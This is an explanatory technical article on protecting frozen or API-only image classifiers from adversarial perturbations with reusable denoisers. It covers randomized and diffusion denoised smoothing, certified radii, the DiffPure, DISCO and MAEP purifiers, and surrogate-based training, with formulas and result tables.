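# Reusing one image denoiser to protect many frozen or API-only classifiers

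## How a denoiser protects a classifier that cannot be changed

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image a label such as "elephant". An attacker can make the network return a wrong label by adding a computed pattern to the image that is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call the pattern an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this practice under "evasion attacks" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

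Given an image x with correct label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y while the length of δ stays within a budget ε. Length here means l2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that attacks with ε = 0.5 often reduce the accuracy of modern classifiers to close to 0%.

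The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. This requires changing the network's weights, which the person who wants the protection often cannot do. A customer of a commercial vision service reaches the model only through an API, which accepts an image and returns labels. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Denoised Smoothing* that even a provider with full control may not want to maintain and validate a second, robust copy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) add in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* that in medicine there are so many pretrained models that retraining them all is impractical, and an owner may keep the weights secret because attackers can use them to recover training data.

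A classifier in any of these positions is frozen, meaning the defender does not or cannot change its weights. The defender can still change the image before it reaches the classifier. A denoiser D is a network that takes in a noisy or attacked image and returns a cleaned one of the same size, so the defended system computes f(D(x)) instead of f(x). Since D outputs an ordinary image, it can go in front of any classifier that accepts images of that kind, so one denoiser might protect many classifiers. How well it protects them depends a good deal on the kind of denoiser.

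### Purifiers and Gaussian denoisers

A purifier is a denoiser meant to remove the adversarial perturbation directly. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known recent design, DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. DiffPure first adds a modest amount of Gaussian noise to the incoming image, enough to wash out the perturbation but not so much that the object in the image is lost too. It then runs the diffusion model backwards to recover a clean image and passes that image to the classifier.

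Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as noise increases, and they bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean one. Neither result guarantees that the classifier will return the right label, so the evidence for a purifier comes from attacking the system and counting the images it still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound on the true robustness, because a better attack can only lower the count.

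The method is still in use. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) put purifiers in front of an unchanged vision-language model that picks products from web-shop pages. Against attackers who knew the model but not the purifier, one diffusion purifier kept 85.0% accuracy. Simple transformations, such as JPEG compression, that lost no more accuracy on clean pages kept at most 40.0%. These results apply only to attackers who did not know the purifier. NIST reports that one group of researchers circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the denoiser as well as the classifier. The choice of test also matters. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences.

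Salman and colleagues' denoiser removes Gaussian noise that the defender deliberately adds, rather than trying to find the attacker's perturbation. This is much easier because the defender knows the noise's exact distribution and can generate unlimited training examples. A theorem shows that the added noise provides the protection.

### Denoised smoothing and its certificate

The procedure, which Salman and colleagues named denoised smoothing, has four steps:

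1. Make n copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Run each copy through the denoiser.
3. Send each denoised copy to the frozen classifier and record the label.
4. Return the most common label, or abstain if its lead is too small to trust.

As n grows, the vote settles on the smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f(D(x + δ)) is most likely to produce when δ is Gaussian noise with variance σ²:

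g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[f(D(x + δ)) = c], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Without D, this is randomized smoothing, the older method for which Cohen and colleagues proved the guarantee. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then the prediction of g provably cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

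R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

In an invented example, a defender sets σ = 0.25 and classifies 10,000 noisy copies of an elephant photograph, and 9,100 are labeled "elephant". The true probability could be slightly below 0.91, so the defender computes a lower confidence bound that fails at most one time in a thousand, which gives about 0.90. The runner-up class can have at most the remaining 0.10. The radius is then 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. An attacker would have to change a single pixel by more than about 82 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by more than about 8 levels each, before the smoothed prediction could change. With a lower bound of 0.99 the radius would be 0.58, and with 0.60 it would be only 0.06. If the bound is 0.5 or lower, the procedure abstains instead of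 certifying a radius.

This works because the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with the image when the attacker moves it by δ, and for a short δ the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible arrangement of labels, given only that "elephant" covers a share pA of the old cloud. With two classes, this arrangement puts all the wrong labels behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, on the side towards which the cloud moves. Even then, "elephant" covers a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted cloud. For pA = 0.90, σ = 0.25 and a perturbation of length 0.25, this share is about 61%, still a majority. It falls to 50% at length 0.32, which is the certified radius.

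The confidence bound depends on the number of samples, so that number limits the radius a defender can certify. Even if the classifier had labeled all 10,000 copies in the example "elephant", the defender could have certified a radius of no more than about 0.80. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples. Increasing σ raises the limit but lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

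A system in daily use would take far fewer samples to make a prediction than to certify one. With fewer samples, an attacker can force the system to abstain by using a perturbation just inside the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie. The theorem also covers only l2 distance, and other distance measures need other kinds of noise.

### Why the classifier needs help, and what the proof covers

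The formula places no conditions on the classifier, so a defender could in principle skip the denoiser. The trouble is that an ordinary classifier performs badly on noisy images, which makes pA small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 on all of them has a total length of about 97, some 300 times the certified radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues observe that at such noise levels natural images and their noisy versions barely overlap as distributions. A network trained on clean photographs has had no practice with anything similar. They solved this by training the classifier on noisy images, which a frozen classifier rules out. Without a denoiser, Salman and colleagues could certify only 4% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 for a standard network, ResNet-50. (ImageNet is the usual large benchmark of photographs, with a thousand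 classes.)

The denoiser turns noisy copies back into images that the classifier can handle. Cohen and colleagues stated their theorem for any function from images to labels, deterministic or random, so the proof still applies to the denoiser followed by the classifier. The guarantee covers only this combination. Salman and colleagues say explicitly that their method makes the combination robust and leaves the original classifier unchanged. The method offers no defence against an attacker who can send images straight to the classifier, bypassing the denoiser and the vote.

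The theorem still holds when the same denoiser is placed in front of a different classifier, but the old radii no longer apply and the defender has to measure pA again. A poor match between the two leaves the theorem valid but produces small radii and frequent abstentions, both of which the defender can measure. A purifier offers no comparable way to detect a poor match, because its measured accuracy in front of the new classifier may be high only because the attack was weak.

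The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same within the certified radius, but that prediction may be wrong. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius above a stated value.

### Two ways to train the denoiser

The obvious training goal is to reproduce the clean image. The mean-squared-error loss, or MSE loss, averages the squared difference between the denoised image and the original over training images x and noise draws δ:

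L_MSE = average of ‖D(x + δ) − x‖²

This needs a pile of images and nothing else: no labels and no classifier.

The stability loss instead makes the classifier's output on the denoised image match its output on the clean image:

L_Stab = average of CE(F(D(x + δ)), f(x))

Here F gives the classifier's probability for every class, f(x) is the classifier's top label on the clean image, and CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that F gives to that label. If the classifier labels the clean photograph "elephant" and gives that label a probability of 0.9 on the denoised copy, the loss is 0.11. If the probability is 0.2, the loss is 1.61. This loss needs no human labels either, because the target is the classifier's own answer.

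The practical difference appears when training adjusts the denoiser's weights θ. Write z = D(x + δ) for the denoised image. By the chain rule, the gradients are

∂L_MSE/∂θ = average of 2(z − x) · ∂z/∂θ

∂L_Stab/∂θ = average of ∂CE/∂F · ∂F/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

The MSE gradient depends only on the images and the denoiser, while the stability gradient also depends on ∂F/∂z, the rate at which the classifier's scores change as its input pixels change. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout, but computing this term exactly requires access to them. As Zhang and colleagues note, the gradient of the stability loss is unavailable when the model is hidden.

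There is a good argument that the stability loss should be worth that trouble. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) shows that a diffusion denoiser's output equals the clean image plus a multiple of the denoiser's error in estimating the noise. The classifier therefore receives images slightly unlike those it trained on. On 3,000 images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, the gap between clean and denoised images widened as σ rose. MSE treats all errors of the same size equally, whereas the stability loss penalises the errors that change the classifier's answer. Hedayatnia and colleagues deal with the gap by retraining the classifier, which isn't possible when the classifier is frozen.

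Reuse complicates this argument because a denoiser trained with the stability loss, unlike one trained with MSE, has adapted to one classifier's reactions, including any that other classifiers do not share.

### Four levels of access

How much of the classifier the defender can reach decides which training methods are open. The literature tends to say "black-box" for everything short of full weights, which hides real differences. Salman and colleagues use the term for a defender who trains on a surrogate classifier, a stand-in that the defender fully controls. Zhang and colleagues object that choosing a sensible stand-in already takes knowledge of the hidden model, and keep the term for a defender who has only queries and outputs. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023) calls that setting "pure" black-box. Four levels are clearer:

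| Access during training | What the defender obtains | Route to the stability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | The whole network, including gradients | Exact gradients through the classifier |
| Class scores | A score for each class, for every image sent | Zeroth-order gradients, or a surrogate |
| Top label only | One label for every image sent | A surrogate, or costly estimates from label changes |
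| No access | Nothing until the denoiser is finished | A surrogate only |

A zeroth-order gradient is an estimate made only from differences between a model's outputs on slightly changed inputs. This works well with scores, because they shift a little when a pixel does. The top label usually stays the same after a small change, so the difference is zero and doesn't show which direction would be an improvement. NIST makes the same distinction among attackers, and describes obtaining only the final label as more restrictive than obtaining confidence scores. MSE training is possible at every level of access, because it never involves the classifier.

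The table covers only training. Running denoised smoothing and computing its certificates require only the classifier's top labels, because both work by counting votes among those labels. If a service returns only the top label for each image, training a denoiser against it is hard, but certification is no harder than with fuller outputs, though it still requires paying for thousands of queries.

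### Measuring what survives a transfer

Published results on reused denoisers come from different classifiers, datasets and radii, and raw accuracies from such different settings are hard to compare. A simple ratio helps. Retained gain, a yardstick coined here and not a standard metric in the field, is the robustness gained with a transferred denoiser divided by the gain with one fitted to the target classifier, both measured from the undefended classifier:

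retained gain = (A_transferred − A_undefended) / (A_fitted − A_undefended)

Each A is an accuracy measured on the same test images under the same conditions. For denoised smoothing, A is certified accuracy at one chosen radius, and "undefended" means the frozen classifier smoothed without a denoiser. For a purifier, A is accuracy under attacks of equal strength, and "undefended" means the bare classifier.

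Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 5% with no denoiser, 45% with a denoiser fitted to it, and 35% with a denoiser trained for another model. The transferred denoiser adds 30 points and the fitted one adds 40, so the retained gain is 75%. The retained gain is zero if the transferred denoiser leaves accuracy unchanged and negative if it lowers it. It can exceed 100% because a fitted denoiser is not always the best one available.

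The ratio becomes unreliable when the fitted denoiser gains little. If the three accuracies were 5%, 6% and 5.5%, the retained gain would be 50%, but on a thousand test images this would amount to only five more correct classifications. The ratio also doesn't show how large the gain is, so it should always appear next to the accuracies used to calculate it.

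## Training a denoiser without any classifier

Training a denoiser with MSE doesn't tie it to any classifier, so this is the simplest way to make one reusable. But such a denoiser may not protect classifiers well, because its training doesn't account for which image details they need. The best evidence on this comes from networks that were not designed as defences.

### Diffusion denoised smoothing, step by step

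In 2022, Carlini and colleagues pointed out that public image generators already contain an excellent Gaussian denoiser. During training, a diffusion model receives a clean image x mixed with noise,

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where ε ~ N(0, I)

and learns to predict ε. The timestep t sets the strength of the noise, because α_t starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as t grows. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image. Training takes a very large pile of images but no classifier, and the ImageNet model that Carlini and colleagues chose does not use class labels either.

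One difference stands in the way. Smoothing adds noise and leaves the image at full strength, whereas the diffusion model expects an image faded by the factor √α_t. A little algebra removes the difference, and the method, which they named diffusion denoised smoothing, then runs as follows:

1. Choose σ and find the timestep t at which σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √α_t.
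3. Run the diffusion model once to get its noise estimate ε̂, and compute the denoised image (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂)/√α_t.
4. Send the denoised image to the frozen classifier and record the label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, take the majority vote, and compute the certified radius from the vote counts as before.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.25 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so the same noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 there. Solving 0.5² = (1 − α_t)/α_t gives α_t = 0.8. The defender picks the timestep with that value and multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, about 0.89, before denoising it. If the defender computes a radius on the wider scale, they halve it to compare it with other published radii.

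Carlini and colleagues run the model once per noisy image, whereas image generators normally run it hundreds of times, removing some noise and adding a smaller amount of fresh noise at each step. The first estimate already uses all the information the noisy image contains about the original, and adding fresh noise can only destroy information. In their examples at σ = 1.0, the full process produced sharp pictures with invented details, while a single pass produced blurry pictures that were more faithful to the originals. Standard classifiers were more accurate on the blurry pictures. A single pass also takes much less computing. On CIFAR-10 the system processed 825 images per second on one A100 GPU, so the 100,000 noisy copies needed for one certificate took about two minutes.

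### How well it works with frozen classifiers

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined two public models without further training: a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and BEiT-large, a 305-million-parameter classifier that correctly labels 88.6% of ordinary validation images. On 1,000 test images, with noise level σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%. The table compares their results with the best earlier ones they list, taking the best of three noise levels at each radius.

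| Certified radius | Diffusion denoised smoothing | Best classifier trained for smoothing | Best earlier denoiser with a frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 57.0% | 41.0% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% | 44.6% | 24.0% |
| 1.5 | 38.1% | 39.8% | 11.0% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 30.4% | not reported |
| 3.0 | 13.1% | 23.4% | not reported |

Carlini and colleagues report a 30-point improvement over denoised smoothing, measured against the 41% reached by Kyungmin Lee's 2021 system. The gap is 38 points when measured against Salman and colleagues' own denoisers, which reached 33%. At radius 3.0, purpose-trained classifiers do much better than the diffusion model. Certifying a radius that large requires heavy noise, and Carlini and colleagues suspect that this makes the diffusion model fill in features of some other class.

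Some of the gain comes from the classifier, because BEiT-large is much stronger than the ResNet-50 used in the earlier work. An experiment on CIFAR-10 helps to separate the classifier's contribution from the denoiser's. Carlini and colleagues put the same diffusion model in front of two frozen classifiers, a vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection and a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.0% with the transformer and 55.7% with the Wide-ResNet, compared with 41% for Salman and colleagues' system. The better denoiser therefore helps even when the classifier has seen no extra data.

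The same experiment shows that one denoiser can serve both classifiers, though not equally well. On ordinary images their accuracies differ by less than 3 points (97.9% and 95.2%), but behind the denoiser they differ by 7. Carlini and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the transformer's greater tolerance of the slightly altered images the denoiser produces. When they briefly trained each classifier on denoised images, the Wide-ResNet gained 8.1 points and the transformer only 2.5, so the Wide-ResNet loses more accuracy by staying frozen.

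Better denoising might reduce that loss of accuracy. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler, which refines the image over 18 steps without adding fresh noise. At σ = 1.0, it raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% and the transformer's from 50.8% to 54.0%, nearly closing the gap between them. But each noisy copy then takes 35 runs of the diffusion model instead of one. They measured only accuracy on denoised images with this sampler and did not compute certificates.

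A further experiment explains why a generator outdoes a denoiser built for the job. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured the transformer's accuracy on the denoised images:

| Noise during training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| σ = 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
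| σ = 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| All three levels | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

A denoiser trained at one noise level is nearly useless at another, and even at its own level it performs worse than a model with broader training. With a diffusion model, the owner can change σ for each classifier or application without retraining.

### What work since 2022 has added

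Most later improvements no longer keep the classifier frozen. Hedayatnia and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test in 2025 with a smaller classifier, BEiT-v2 base, which has 87 million parameters. With the classifier frozen behind the diffusion model, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62%. Ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images raised this to 68%. Their method, which finds the noise draws whose denoised images mislead the classifier most and fine-tunes on those, raised it to 74%. They tested on only 100 images, too few to show that 74% is better than 71.1%. The comparison within their experiment is more useful, and it shows that this classifier's certified accuracy was about 12 points lower when frozen than when fine-tuned with their method.

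Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, merge the denoiser and the classifier into one network. They train it to give similar internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it with class labels, so that it labels a noisy image in one pass. On ImageNet it beat Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. Heavy computation is a weakness of diffusion-based smoothing. Lei and colleagues report that one variant, which denoises in several steps and takes extra votes, needed 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image. However, their method trains a new classifier, so it can't be used to protect an existing one.

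*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the classifier frozen. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and builds an image in steps, each nudged towards the input image. Every nudge reveals a little of the input and so gives an attacker a little influence. The method tracks the total influence and stops nudging when it reaches the amount a single noisy copy at noise level σ would allow, so the usual formula for the radius still holds. In a test with BEiT-large on 250 ImageNet images at σ = 1.0, Carlini and colleagues' single pass classified 62.0% of images correctly with a certificate of any size, against 60.4% for the new method with five votes per sample. The new method did better under heavier noise, leading by 46.8% to 38.4% at σ = 1.5 and by 32.0% to 26.8% at σ = 2.0.

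None of these three raises the certified accuracy of a frozen classifier at radius 0.5 above the 71.1% reached in 2022. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) replaces the single global noise level but still uses the basic recipe, a diffusion denoiser followed by a standard classifier, to build its base classifiers.

### Purifiers: DiffPure, DISCO and MAEP

DiffPure's main setting is the timestep, which controls how much noise it adds to an image before running the diffusion model backwards. The timestep ranges from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise), and Nie and colleagues used 0.1 for most CIFAR-10 tests and 0.15 for ImageNet. As they increased the timestep, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell.

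Nie and colleagues measured most of their results against l∞ attacks, which limit the largest change to any single pixel value instead of the total length of the perturbation. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels. Against an attack with that budget that used gradients through the whole system, three different frozen classifiers protected by the same ImageNet diffusion model had robust accuracies (accuracies on attacked images) of 40.9%, 44.4% and 43.2%. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method is too slow for real-time use and that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours.

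Ho and Vasconcelos (2022) took a different approach in *DISCO*, a purifier that works with many classifiers. They reasoned that an imperceptible attack leaves the overall structure of an image intact, so a purifier only has to repair local detail and does not need to model whole images. An encoder turns the attacked image into a map with 64 features at every pixel. For each pixel, a small network then takes the features from the surrounding 3-by-3 neighbourhood and predicts the clean colour. Because the network computes each pixel separately from its surroundings, the same weights work for images of any size. The purifier has 1.6 million parameters, compared with 552 million in the ImageNet diffusion model.

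Its training minimises what later authors call the purification loss:

L_purify = average of ‖D(x_a) − x‖₁

Here x_a is an attacked version of the clean image x, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences between pixel values. This resembles the MSE loss, but with attacked images instead of noisy ones and absolute differences instead of squared ones. The formula contains no classifier, but producing x_a requires attacking one. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ho and Vasconcelos attacked a ResNet-18. The attacked classifier doesn't have to be the one DISCO will protect, so the defender can use any classifier they have.

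This dependence seems to do little harm. On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, the purifier trained on attacks against ResNet-18 gave a VGG-16 classifier a robust accuracy of 86.3% and a Wide-ResNet 85.6%, both higher than the 76.0% it gave ResNet-18 itself. Training also doesn't take much data. With 5,000 training pairs from 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, robust accuracy on ImageNet was 59.8%, compared with 68.2% with 50,000 pairs from all classes. The attacker did not know about the purifier in any of these tests, and Ho and Vasconcelos report that a single DISCO stage is vulnerable to an attacker who does.

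MAEP, short for Masked AutoEncoder Purifier, builds on the same loss. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, divide the attacked image into tiny patches, hide half of them, and train the network to rebuild the clean image from the rest. One part of the loss covers the visible patches, where the network has to remove the perturbation. The other covers the hidden patches, where it has to infer the clean content from its surroundings. With absolute differences the two parts add up to

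L_MAEP = average of ‖D(M ⊙ x_a) − x‖₁

where M ⊙ x_a is the attacked image with the hidden patches blanked out. With no patches hidden, this is exactly DISCO's loss. In use, MAEP sees the entire image. On CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet, it reached 92.3% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 89.3% and 85.3% for DISCO in the same tests. A network trained by masking first and purification afterwards reached only 61.5% under attack, so the gain depends on combining the two in one loss.

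Neither purifier's loss includes clean images as inputs, yet both purifiers do little damage to clean images. Chen and Lu suggest that a clean image and its attacked version are so close that the purifier shifts both in nearly the same direction, subtracting from the clean image a perturbation it never contained. To imitate this, they subtracted attack perturbations from clean CIFAR-10 training images. An undefended ResNet-18 labelled 89.9% of the resulting images correctly, which is close to DISCO's accuracy on clean images. This explanation would also explain why DISCO scored higher on attacked images (76.9%) than on clean ones (69.8%) on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with a hundred classes.

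### How a diffusion purifier can cost the classifier accuracy

Chen and Lu base their main argument on what they call classifier generalisation, the ability of a classifier to label images that differ somewhat from its training data. Developers train classifiers on images with shifted colours, rotations or blends of two pictures, so that a cat in an unusual colour is still labelled a cat. They usually avoid such alterations when training diffusion models, because the model would learn to generate unnatural pictures. The classifier can therefore label a wider range of images than the diffusion model learns to generate. When an image is within the classifier's range but outside the diffusion model's, the purifier pulls it towards the nearest match in its training data and may move it away from a version the classifier would have labelled correctly.

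They derive this from Nie and colleagues' theorem that added noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. The theorem applies equally to an attacker's perturbation and to a harmless change such as different lighting. Let y = Ax + n be an image x after a transformation A and added noise n. At a timestep of zero the purifier returns y unchanged, and at the largest timestep it returns an unrelated sample from its training distribution. At the settings DiffPure uses, the output lies in between, so the purifier partly undoes the harmless change as well. This shows that the image will drift, but whether it drifts across a class boundary has to be tested by experiment.

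On ImageNet, images purified by DiffPure drifted further from the originals than those purified by MAEP, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.5 decibels against 34.8. This corresponds to a typical error per pixel value of about 14 brightness levels for DiffPure and about 5 for MAEP.

To test the effect on labels, Chen and Lu built ColoredImageNet by applying the colour styles of 20 ImageNet pictures to every image in the test set. Accuracy fell about twice as much on the recoloured images with DiffPure and two later diffusion purifiers, ScoreOpt and MimicDiffusion, as it did with MAEP. The diffusion purifiers also lost more accuracy than MAEP on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of common image corruptions, where ScoreOpt did especially badly. Chen and Lu designed MAEP, so their comparison is not neutral, but Nie and colleagues had already acknowledged the sensitivity to colour.

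### Moving a purifier to another dataset

A harder test of reuse is to train the purifier on one dataset and protect a classifier for another. Chen and Lu did this with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table below adds the retained gain, where the fitted denoiser is one trained on the target classifier's own dataset. Because the undefended classifiers scored 0% under attack, the retained gain is the transferred accuracy divided by the fitted accuracy.

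| Transfer | Purifier | Robust accuracy, fitted | Robust accuracy, transferred | Retained gain | Clean accuracy, fitted → transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 89.45% | 69.00% | 77% | 89.58% → 94.50% |
| | DISCO | 85.33% | 87.44% | 102% | 89.26% → 89.78% |
| | MAEP | 88.73% | 84.73% | 95% | 92.30% → 91.58% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | DiffPure | 61.19% | 40.00% | 65% | 61.98% → 81.00% |
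| | DISCO | 76.91% | 69.22% | 90% | 69.78% → 72.50% |
| | MAEP | 76.22% | 68.75% | 90% | 73.67% → 75.37% |
| CIFAR-10 to ImageNet | DISCO | 70.44% | 69.12% | 98% | 77.54% → 76.61% |
| | MAEP | 73.94% | 70.62% | 96% | 77.97% → 77.84% |

DiffPure loses 20 points or more when transferred between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in either direction, even though both datasets contain small pictures of everyday things. DISCO and MAEP keep at least 90% of their gain. Their transfer to ImageNet is the most striking result, because they were trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels and then cleaned much larger photographs. MAEP trained on CIFAR-10 scored higher on ImageNet than the 67.1% Chen and Lu quote for DiffPure with an ImageNet diffusion model. Repairing local detail apparently requires little knowledge of what the picture shows. Chen and Lu did not try a CIFAR-10 diffusion model on ImageNet, so their experiment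 doesn't show how well a diffusion purifier would handle the change of resolution.

The clean accuracies in the last column fit poorly with Chen and Lu's explanation. If DiffPure pulled CIFAR-10 images towards CIFAR-100, the classifier should have made more mistakes on clean images. Instead, its clean accuracy rose to 94.50%, close to the undefended classifier's 94.78%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 61.98% to 81.00%, compared with 81.66% undefended. It seems more likely that the purifier changed the images very little and left much of the perturbation in place. The transferred DiffPure scores are also all whole or half percentages, which suggests that only a few hundred images were tested. The loss of robustness is too large to be explained by sampling error, but its cause is uncertain.

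All of these attacks were non-adaptive, as Chen and Lu state, which makes a large difference to the absolute numbers. With the same type of classifier and the same attack budget on CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 70.6% under Nie and colleagues' own adaptive attack, about 19 points below the 89.45% in the table. The retained gains therefore show how well a purifier transfers between classifiers when attackers are unaware of it. An informed attacker might change the ranking as well as the scores.

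### When a classifier-free denoiser is enough

A public diffusion model is the natural first choice for a defender who wants certificates, provided that it was trained on images like those the classifier will receive and that small perturbations are the main concern. On ImageNet, it outperforms purpose-trained classifiers up to a radius of about 1.0. As a quick test, the defender can add noise to a few hundred typical images, denoise them, and check how often the classifier gives them the same labels as the originals. If agreement is low, fitting the denoiser to the classifier can improve results. Hedayatnia and colleagues recovered 12 points by adapting the classifier instead, which gives a rough idea of the possible gain.

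That check is unreliable for a purifier. DiffPure with the wrong training data scored higher on clean images than DiffPure with the right data, so it would have passed, but it would then have failed on many more attacked images. Finding out how well a purifier protects a classifier on new images requires attacking the complete system. If attackers are unlikely to know about the purifier, the evidence favours a local one such as DISCO or MAEP, which kept working on new datasets and after a large change in resolution.

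Changes of colour are the best-documented hazard for diffusion purifiers. A product photographed under coloured light, or a medical slide with a different stain, could cause problems even when the classifier handles such images well. The effect of different subject matter is harder to judge because these transfers used only datasets of ordinary photographs. A denoiser trained on photographs may not work on X-rays or satellite images. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Chen and Lu have tested diffusion denoised smoothing with a model trained on the wrong dataset.

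## Training against stand-in classifiers when the real one is hidden

A defender who cannot see the classifier's weights can compute the gradient of the stability loss through a surrogate classifier, hoping that both classifiers depend on the same details of the image. Salman and colleagues tried this in 2020 and measured how much certified accuracy remains when the surrogate differs from the real classifier.

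### The procedure and its cost

Their method for a hidden classifier runs as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ and train a denoiser with the MSE loss.
2. Put the denoiser in front of a surrogate with fixed weights and continue training with the stability loss. The surrogate supplies both the target label and the gradient.
3. Remove the surrogate and put the denoiser in front of the hidden classifier.
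4. Run denoised smoothing and compute each certified radius from the hidden classifier's votes.

The second stage drops the MSE loss, so the first stage affects the result only by providing the starting weights. Salman and colleagues also tried using the true labels in the second stage instead of the surrogate's predictions, with about the same results.

The ImageNet experiments used DnCNN, a convolutional denoiser published in 2017, and four V100 GPUs. The first stage made five passes through the training images and took about 9 hours. The second made 20 more passes and took another 36 hours with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, 38 with ResNet-34 and 42 with ResNet-50. Computing gradients through the surrogate lengthened each pass by only 3% to 21%, so most of the extra time came from the additional passes. A separate denoiser was trained for each noise level, so a defender who wants a choice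 of three levels has to run the whole procedure three times.

Training on CIFAR-10 takes much less compute than on ImageNet. On a single P100 GPU, DnCNN needed about 47 minutes for the first stage and 19 for the second. Salman and colleagues could therefore also skip the MSE stage and train with the stability loss from scratch, which took 600 passes and almost 10 hours. They did not try this on ImageNet because of the compute required.

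### How much certified accuracy carries over

On ImageNet, the hidden classifier was a ResNet-50 and the surrogate was a smaller ResNet. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 4% without a denoiser, 31% with a denoiser trained through the surrogate, and 33% with one fitted to the ResNet-50 itself. The surrogate-trained denoiser therefore retained 27 of the 29 points gained by the fitted one, or 93%. On CIFAR-10, where the hidden classifier was a ResNet-110, the corresponding accuracies were 3%, 20% and 41%, so it retained only 45% of the gain. The table gives the same comparison at other radii, with accuracies in the order no denoiser, surrogate-trained denoiser, fitted denoiser.

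| Certified radius | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Retained gain | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32%, 48%, 50% | 89% | 7%, 45%, 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 4%, 31%, 33% | 93% | 3%, 20%, 41% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 2%, 19%, 20% | 94% | 0%, 15%, 28% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 0%, 12%, 14% | 86% | 0%, 13%, 19% | 68% |
| 1.25 | 0%, 7%, 11% | 64% | 0%, 11%, 16% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 0%, 4%, 6% | 67% | 0%, 10%, 13% | 77% |

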